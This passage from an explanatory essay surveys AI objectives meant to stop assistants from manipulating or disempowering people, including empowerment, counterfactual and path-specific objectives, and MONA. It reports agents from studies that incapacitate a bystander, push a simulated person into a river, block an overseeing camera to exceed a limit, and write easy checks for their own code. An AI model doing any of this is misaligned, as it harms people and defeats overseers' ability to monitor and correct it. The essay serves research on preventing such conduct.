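| She can go to the shops, her friend's house or the garden, or stay in | 4 | 2 bits |
| The assistant has locked the front door | 2 | 1 bit |
| The assistant has sedated her, and she stays in bed | 1 | 0 bits |
| The assistant has manipulated her into staying in, with every door open | 4 | 2 bits |

Empowerment therefore falls when Ruth is sedated or confined, but not when the assistant manipulates what she wants. It also falls when the assistant does not reliably do what she says. If she asks for one of two things and gets the one she asked for 90% of the time, her empowerment is about 0.53 bits instead of 1. If the assistant ignores her and picks at random, it is 0.

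The measure also misses manipulated beliefs. If the assistant tells her that a working lift is broken, her empowerment stays the same, because walking to the lift would still take her downstairs. Even an assistant that always did the opposite of what she asked would leave her with a full bit of empowerment, because she could get what she wanted by asking for the opposite, and the formula does not require her to know this.

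Empowerment also doesn't measure whether the outcomes are good. A choice among four kinds of soup counts for 2 bits, the same as a choice among the four places in the table. A designer can group similar outcomes, but must then decide which differences matter, as Berlin found when he tried to count options. Byrnes questions whether empowerment has a useful exact definition, partly because of such choices.

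A variant, *effective* empowerment, drops the maximum and uses the choices the person tends to make. Suppose that after a summer of manipulation Ruth stays in on 97% of days and goes to each of the other places on 1%. Her effective empowerment is then about 0.24 bits, which reflects the change. But a novelist who stays in on 97% of days because she loves her work would get the same score. An assistant that maximised this measure might unsettle people who already know what they want.

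### Assistants that clear the way

Empowerment appeals to designers because an assistant can increase it without working out what a person wants. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that controls four doors and sees a person approaching. If the robot guesses which door she wants, it may open the wrong one. If it maximises her empowerment, it opens two of them, since the third is too small for her and the fourth leads to a place she can already reach. The paper also compares a robot that clears a blocked hallway with one that carries the person down it. Both get her to the end, but only the first leaves her as the main actor.

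The idea was tested on a grid where heavy blocks trap a simulated person who is trying to reach a goal. The assistant can move the blocks but cannot see the goal. The table gives the results of 100 trials in which the person starts at the centre with a block on every side.

| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 2.57 |
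| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every square on the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Assistants that infer a goal sometimes push a block onto the square the person is trying to reach. The person then waits beside it, which gives the assistant no new information, so both stay stuck. The empowerment assistant would move the block, because a free square gives the person one more place to go. But it takes longer because it also opens routes the person never uses. Inferring the goal works better when the assistant knows the possible goals. Du and colleagues also report that a simplified measure of empowerment helped real people play Lunar Lander by making the craft more stable.

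Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. They wanted an assistant that would write the obvious parts and stop when the programmer had a real decision to make. For training, they cut finished programs at random points and used the assistant's model, as it was before this training, to estimate how probable the text after each cut was. They then trained the assistant to suggest the longest stretch of that text that was probable enough as a whole.

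Suppose the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.6, given what comes before. The first three have a combined probability of 0.92, and all four have a combined probability of 0.55. With a cut-off of 0.8, the assistant learns to write three and leave the fourth to the programmer.

This is only a rough stand-in for empowerment. The unpredictability of the programmer's next step sets an upper limit on how much information the step can carry about the finished program, but it may carry far less. For example, nobody can predict whether she will call a variable "total" or "sum", but the choice doesn't affect what the program does. One advantage over training on approval is that the assistant learns from existing programs, so during training it cannot gain by making programmers easier to predict or please.

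Ellis and colleagues first tested their assistants on 554 competition problems, with another language model acting as the programmer. The best assistant more than doubled the share of problems solved compared with the strongest alternative. The researchers then had 18 people use one of their assistants and a comparison assistant for 15 minutes each, without knowing which was which. The comparison assistant was the same model without the extra training, limited to short suggestions.

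| | Trained to empower | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Suggestions per person | About 208 | About 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

People evidently liked an assistant that interrupted less. The study with people cannot separate the effect of the training from that of shorter suggestions. In the simulated tests, however, limiting an untrained model to very short suggestions did not produce equally good programs. Participants accepted fewer than one in ten suggestions from either assistant. The study covered only competition problems and did not measure whether people could still program without help, which would be closer to agency in Ruth's sense.

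### The person in the corridor

All these assistants serve one person, but most homes and hospitals contain several people. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, added a second simulated person, the bystander, to a grid like the one Du and colleagues used. They trained assistants to increase only the first person's empowerment. The two people do not compete, because each earns a reward for reaching a goal and both can stand on the same square when they get there.

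In one layout, a box traps the user in a corner. The assistant learns to push the box into a narrow corridor, which frees the user and shuts the bystander in. The user would have gained just as much if the assistant had moved aside. The assistant could also pull the box back out, but its objective does not reward doing so. Yang and colleagues then kept the walls and the box in place and varied the positions of the goals and of the key that each person has to collect first. The assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 106 of 110 versions. In the other four, the goal was in the corridor, where the assistant could not push the box.

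In another layout, the assistant could also freeze the bystander for four steps at a time. It learned to do this and did it more often as training went on, although it received no reward for disabling anyone. Freezing the bystander went together with higher empowerment for the user, possibly because the two cannot pass through each other and a moving neighbour gets in the way. The bystander was only a marker on a grid, but the assistant learned to incapacitate one simulated person because doing so left another with more options.

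The same could happen on a small scale in Ruth's building. An assistant that maximised her options might hold the lift at her floor all day or book the only taxi with a ramp every afternoon. Her neighbours would then have fewer options, even if she never went out.

Yang and colleagues had the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In the 106 versions where the bystander had lost empowerment, the new assistant increased it in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user, whom the assistant was mainly meant to help, reached the goal less often. The assistant would also need to know what every bystander can do, which is hard in a building full of strangers.

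These results depend partly on the layouts, which Yang and colleagues designed by hand. They say the harm does not occur in every layout. It requires a bottleneck, such as a corridor that only one person can use at a time. The assistants also estimated empowerment by assuming that people move at random, so they valued routes that nobody wanted to take. An assistant that knew where the two people were going might have freed the user without blocking the corridor, but it would have had to infer their goals, which empowerment was meant to avoid.

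## Objectives that remove the reason to influence people

An agent that infers people's goals may gain by changing those goals. Designers could remove that gain by choosing a target that the agent's actions cannot affect.

### The reward in the envelope

Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with an envelope. Suppose designers tell an agent to maximise the reward that someone wrote on a note in an envelope an hour ago. The agent may have to open the envelope or question the writer to learn what the reward is, but it cannot change what was written. If the designers instead tell the agent to maximise whatever reward the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the note itself, and it does best by choosing a reward that is very easy to satisfy.

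The designers could also tell the agent to maximise the reward that someone would have written down in an hour's time if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write down a reward itself, but it gains nothing by doing so, because it would learn nothing about what the person would otherwise have written.

In Ruth's case, the hour-old note is like her present preference, the note still to come is like her later choice, and the note from a world without the agent is like her counterfactual choice. The counterfactual note allows for changes of mind she would have had anyway, such as giving up her exercises and settling for the taxi.

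Armstrong and colleagues show how to convert any learning process in this way. The designers choose a default policy, π, which says what the agent would have done. In each possible world μ, the probability of a reward function R is then

P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) × P(R | h)

Here *h* is a complete history of the agent's actions and observations. The formula uses the reward function that the original learning process would have arrived at after each history the default policy could produce in that world. The agent's real actions do not appear on the right-hand side. They can help the agent find out which world it is in, but they cannot change the result for any world, so the process is uninfluenceable.

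Suppose the assistant assigns a 60% probability to Ruth being someone who, without the assistant, would choose the taxi with probability 0.9, and a 40% probability to her being someone who would choose it with probability 0.2. The probability that the taxi is the right target is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. Reading last year's diary might change the 60%, but frightening her into staying indoors would not, provided the assistant, unlike the heroin agent, accounts for the fact that either kind of person would stay in if frightened.

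### What the counterfactual costs

The default policy can determine whose answer counts. On the grid, the agent that always followed the mother's answer used this construction with a default policy of walking east, where she stood. If the default had been to walk west, the father's answer would have been the correct one. For Ruth, "without the assistant" could mean that her family hires a carer, that she moves in with her daughter, or that they buy a rival product. Her life in September would be different in each case, so the designers would have to choose one case and estimate how she would have lived, without being able to observe it.

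The designers would also lose most of their ability to correct the agent while it runs. Suppose Ruth tells the assistant in June to stop reading her messages aloud in front of visitors. With a counterfactual target, her complaint matters only as evidence of what she would have wanted if she had never had an assistant. In that case, she would have had no reason to complain, because no assistant would have read her messages aloud. The designers could ask what the counterfactual Ruth would say if she watched the real assistant at work, but they would then have to estimate her reactions to things that never happened to her. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to specify and modify.

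They also describe an arithmetic method for making a process unriggable. Suppose the assistant can keep to Ruth's recorded wish to walk, W, or ask her again, in which case she is equally likely to say W or "stay in", S. Asking changes the average reward function from W to ½W + ½S, so the process is riggable. The method cancels this change by adding the difference, ½W − ½S, to the reward function for whichever answer she gives. If she says W, the assistant maximises 1½W − ½S, and if she says S, it maximises ½W + ½S. These average to W, so the assistant can no longer change the average by asking. But if she says she wants to walk, it works against whatever she might have enjoyed about staying in, and if she says she wants to stay in, it gives walking and staying in equal weight.

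### The man who wanted to be a poet

Even a target that the agent cannot change may give it a reason to change the person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He is doing nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to pursue it. If he became a poet, he would come to dislike the life.

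Suppose the assistant serves Derek's present preference, so it counts the ambitious Derek's scores at every step. He values being a poet, so the assistant encourages him to become one. Derek then changes and scores each further step of this life at −10, but the assistant ignores these scores and keeps encouraging him. After 30 such steps, the changed Derek's scores add up to −300, while the assistant's own total has kept rising.

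The assistant gains nothing from changing what Derek wants. It does so because the only way to give him what he originally wanted has that effect. A counterfactual target has the same result, because without the assistant Derek would have kept dreaming of poetry and never found out that he disliked it.

Some people will think the assistant is right to help, because Derek's ambition never depended on being happy. That is a fair reason to encourage him to try, but a much weaker reason to push him to continue once he wants something else.

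In another of their examples, the assistant meets a person's original goal by changing it. Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The assistant can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. The original Charlie scores this outcome at 0 and his present habits at −1. The anxious Charlie, who has to live with the outcome, scores it at −5.

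### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for agents that can change what people want. Five of them correspond to the four targets. The other three are:

- *Constrained real-time reward*, which serves what the person wants at each moment, but allows only policies under which her wants develop as they would have with the agent inactive.
- *Myopic reward*, which counts only the next step, scored by what she wants now.
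- *ParetoUD*, which requires every version of the person to find the policy at least as good as inaction.

The table shows what an agent would do under each objective for Derek and for Bob, whom a recommender can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob starts in his natural state, and the recommender plans at least three steps ahead, except under myopic reward.

| Objective | Target | Bob | Derek | Main failure |
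|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Later choice | Shows him conspiracy theories | Leaves him alone | Influence |
| Final reward | Later choice | Shows him conspiracy theories | Makes him a poet, then stops at the last step | Influence |
| Initial reward | Present preference | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Lock-in, and sometimes influence |
| Natural shifts reward | Counterfactual choice | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Influence, and no help in improving on how he would have developed |
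| Privileged reward | Idealised choice | Depends on which Bob the designers favour | Depends on which Derek they favour | Influence, especially if they choose badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | None of the four | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Inaction |
| Myopic reward | None of the four | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Influence, and weaker performance |
| ParetoUD | None of the four | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Inaction |

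Under final reward, the agent stops encouraging Derek just before the end, presumably because he then returns to his old ambition and gives his time as a poet a good score. Carroll and colleagues think this objective gives an agent the most freedom to influence people, because it ignores everything they wanted before the end.

Initial reward leads to lock-in when the designers record someone's wants at a bad moment. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist then, the system will keep him one, and if he returns to his natural state by chance, it will influence him to become one again. Asking him again later does not help, because he will ask to stay as he is.

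In a cooking game, a robot helper could either force a change in a person's tastes or prevent one, depending on which tastes it serves. The robot and a human player make soup together, and the player comes to enjoy whichever task she has just done. At first she likes only delivering the finished dishes. A robot that serves this initial taste has reason to stop her from ever putting an onion in a pot, in case she starts to enjoy it. A robot that serves her taste at each moment has reason to keep her away from the plates until she takes up onions, because each soup needs three onions but only one plate, which gives someone who likes onions more to enjoy. Carroll and colleagues worked out these incentives by reasoning about the game, without training robots to play it.

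The counterfactual objective has a different problem with clickbait. A reader who had seen only ordinary news would still trust the headlines, so her scores would favour clickbait. Because the agent uses those scores, it serves clickbait every time, even though the actual reader stopped trusting it long ago.

Carroll and colleagues chose the numbers in these examples, and the examples show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. An objective that fails with Derek might serve most people well, especially if the agent has little power to change them.

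### A veto for every possible self

ParetoUD tries to allow good influence without deciding in advance which influence is legitimate. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total score of policy π in the eyes of the person whose wants are θ. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ the person could come to have.

Among the policies that pass, the agent picks a *Pareto efficient* one, meaning that no other passing policy would be better for one version of the person without being worse for another. Carroll and colleagues note that under each of the other seven objectives, an agent's existence can be harmful by the standards of at least one version of the person it serves.

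The drawback is that a single objection stops the agent. Bob's natural self objects to conspiracy theories, so the system must never show him any, which is a good result. But the tired Diana objects to nudges, so the personal trainer can never get her off the couch. Ruth's assistant could not nag her about her exercises if she preferred silence on a cold morning in June, even though she had asked for nagging in March.

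The rule also becomes stricter as the agent becomes more powerful. It gives a veto to every self that the person could become under some policy, including selves that only manipulation could produce. If the assistant is persuasive enough to make Ruth terrified of traffic, the terrified Ruth may veto a taxi that a less persuasive assistant could book. Designers could exclude such selves, but they would then have to define manipulation, and the rule was meant to spare them from deciding which influence is legitimate.

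A unanimous vote does not guarantee a good result either. Every version of Charlie prefers drinking two units of water to drinking one, so the rule allows the assistant to make him anxious. In this model, each version of him can judge how much he drinks, but none can object to being made more anxious.

The rule also needs a definition of inaction. For a recommender, this might be a plain list of popular items. For an assistant that already dispenses Ruth's tablets, doing nothing could be dangerous, and almost any policy would be better. The designers might instead compare policies with the care she had before the assistant arrived, but a policy could then pass just because that care was poor.

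Carroll and colleagues suggest that if the rule permits nothing, designers should ask whether to build the system at all. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help friends and relatives in acceptable ways without a settled theory of which of a person's wishes count when those wishes change.

### Ignoring gains that come through opinions

Designers can change which effects count toward an agent's objective, rather than whose preferences count. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose that an agent should ignore any reward it would gain by changing a protected variable, such as a person's opinions. They call such a variable *delicate* if it is hard to say what value it should have and deliberate action could easily damage it.

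The designers first decide which variables to protect. They then estimate how those variables would develop if the agent took some default action. To score a possible action, they let everything else respond to it but hold the protected variables to that estimate:

score(action) = expected reward, given the action's effects on everything else and the protected variables as they would be by default

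Suppose Ruth's assistant can pass on an invitation in the morning or in the evening. It earns a reward of 1 if she prefers to stay in, because that is easy to arrange, and 0.5 on average if she wants to go out. She has a 70% chance of wanting to go out in the morning and a 20% chance in the evening.

| | Morning | Evening |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary score | 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65 | 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.90 |
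| Path-specific score, with the morning as the default | 0.65 | 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65 |

The ordinary assistant waits until evening, but the path-specific one has no reason to, because it scores the two times as though her wishes would be the same at both.

Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate the idea with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns a reward of 1, and a short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. If the designers mark the person's position as protected, the agent scores every plan as though he will stay where he is, so the short path appears blocked and the agent takes the long one. The designers could instead have penalised pushing people into rivers, but the method is meant for variables such as political views, for which nobody can write down a suitable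 penalty.

This approach can account for some changes in a person's opinions that a fixed target would ignore. Before each decision, the agent can observe the person's actual opinions and predict how they would develop from there. If Ruth changes her mind after talking to her friend, the assistant will plan around her new opinion. Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier proposals are special cases of the method, including the counterfactual construction and the proposal to learn a model of someone's preferences and then freeze it.

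The method requires a reliable diagram of what affects what and some way to observe the protected variables. Beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot in general determine the score, because it combines two situations that never occur together. Ruth's surroundings must respond to the assistant's action while her opinions develop as if it had done something else. Designers would have to use a simulation or make further assumptions. A poor estimate may lead to bad choices, but it gives the assistant no reason to change Ruth's opinions as long as the estimate does not depend on what the assistant does.

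An objective can also leave the assistant a reason to influence people if the list of protected variables is incomplete. If the designers protect Ruth's opinions but not her alertness, the assistant can still gain by sedating her.

### Having no reason to change someone and having a reason to protect them

An agent that ignores gains made by influencing Ruth's opinions has no reason to change them, but also no reason to protect them. If waiting until evening saved the assistant 0.01 in effort, it would wait, and she would turn down just as many invitations as before.

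The agent in the ice cream example behaves similarly when it acts at random 10% of the time. It sometimes pushes the person into the river by accident, then takes the short path because it is now clear. Its average reward rises from 1 to 1.43. Farquhar and colleagues consider this kind of adaptability desirable in many cases. But even if the agent could pull the person out, its objective would give it no reason to.

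The recommender that was penalized for moving users' tastes away from a baseline had a reason to keep them close to it. Similarly, an assistant penalized for changes in Ruth's opinions might try to change her mind back after her friend persuaded her of something. A path-specific assistant would have no reason to interfere. To protect Ruth only from harmful changes, designers would have to specify which changes are harmful. The path-specific method tries to avoid having to do this.

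Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require *stability*. A variable is stable if actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. Their method suits variables that are easy to damage on purpose but hard to damage by accident, which they compare to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but survives clumsy handling.

They tested it in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, with users' interests as the protected variable. Across 100 runs, three versions of the method slowed the change in users' interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Users' interests still changed because, in this simulation, even random recommendations change them somewhat, and accurate ones change them faster by showing the same topics more often. Context swapping, the remedy Krueger and colleagues had tried, slowed the change at first but led to more change in the end.

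The result depends on a rule that made users' interests unstable, and real people's interests may be more stable. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since they already withstand pressure from many sides. Some may be more stable than others, since in the experiment on X the feed shifted people's attitudes but had no significant effect on their partisanship.

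They also describe how a system with a harmless motive could regularly do harm. Suppose the articles that most interest someone also make her more extreme. A recommender with no reason to radicalise her would still choose those articles because they interest her. Removing the motive to influence people reduces harm only to the extent that the harm depended on that motive.

### Overseers who look ahead

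A newer method, *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma, Lindner and colleagues, 2025), removes the agent's reason to plan for later rewards by training it to maximise its reward one step at a time. Part of that reward is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step is likely to be later. Later outcomes do not affect the reward for that step, so the agent earns no extra reward for a plan that succeeds in ways the overseer did not foresee.

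In one test, an agent pushed boxes into a hole while a camera watched, and the designers wanted it to push in only one. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with a box and then push in more, but with the new method it did not. In another test, a language model wrote checks for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write checks that were easy to pass, and the new method prevented this too.

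These tests covered tampering with evidence and standards, and the people in them had no wants that the agent could change. The results are still relevant to influence that takes several steps to work. The method does not prevent manipulation that works in a single step, such as flattering the overseer. It also relies on the overseer's foresight. If the ambitious Derek were the overseer, he would approve the first step towards becoming a poet.

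### Learning from several people

The counterfactual and path-specific methods both need an estimate of what a person would want if the agent had not influenced her. Other people can provide some of the evidence for this estimate. A *shared value prior* is an agent's starting assumption that the people it learns from have broadly similar values. If one person seems to want something very unusual, the agent will attribute this partly to error, chance or outside influence rather than entirely to her values.

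Suppose the assistant rates how much people recovering from a broken hip value getting out, on a scale from 0 to 10. Others average 7, and their values vary around this with a variance of 1. By September, Ruth's behaviour on a given day suggests a value of 2, but one day's behaviour is a noisy guide, with a variance of 3. The standard way to combine the two gives her own behaviour a weight of 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25, so the estimate is

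0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 7 = 5.75

If the assistant had made her behaviour drop from 7 to 2, its estimate of what she values would have fallen by only 1.25, so it would have much less to gain from manipulating her than if it had taken her behaviour at face value.

This protection weakens as the assistant collects more evidence. If it treats 30 days of her behaviour as independent observations, their average has a variance of 0.1 and gets a weight of about 0.91, so the estimate falls to about 2.45. A better model would include the possibility that one summer of manipulation distorted all 30 days in the same way, so more observation would not make the assistant so confident.

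The prior can also mislead the assistant about unusual people. Someone who has always loved staying at home would get the same estimate of 5.75 after one day, and the assistant might keep offering her outings she doesn't want. This is acceptable if it only makes the offers more frequent, but a serious problem if it leads the assistant to override her refusals.

If the same assistant works in many homes, it may influence everyone at once. Suppose the average for other people falls from 7 to 3 because their assistants have been withholding invitations too. Ruth's estimate after one day then falls to 2.75, and her behaviour no longer looks unusual. Designers could base the average only on people who have never used the assistant, but as more people use it, those who have never used it may become less like Ruth.

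A shared prior also cannot correct a mistake the agent makes about everyone. Almost anyone forced to take heroin will seek more of it, so comparing people would only make the heroin agent more confident that they all want it.
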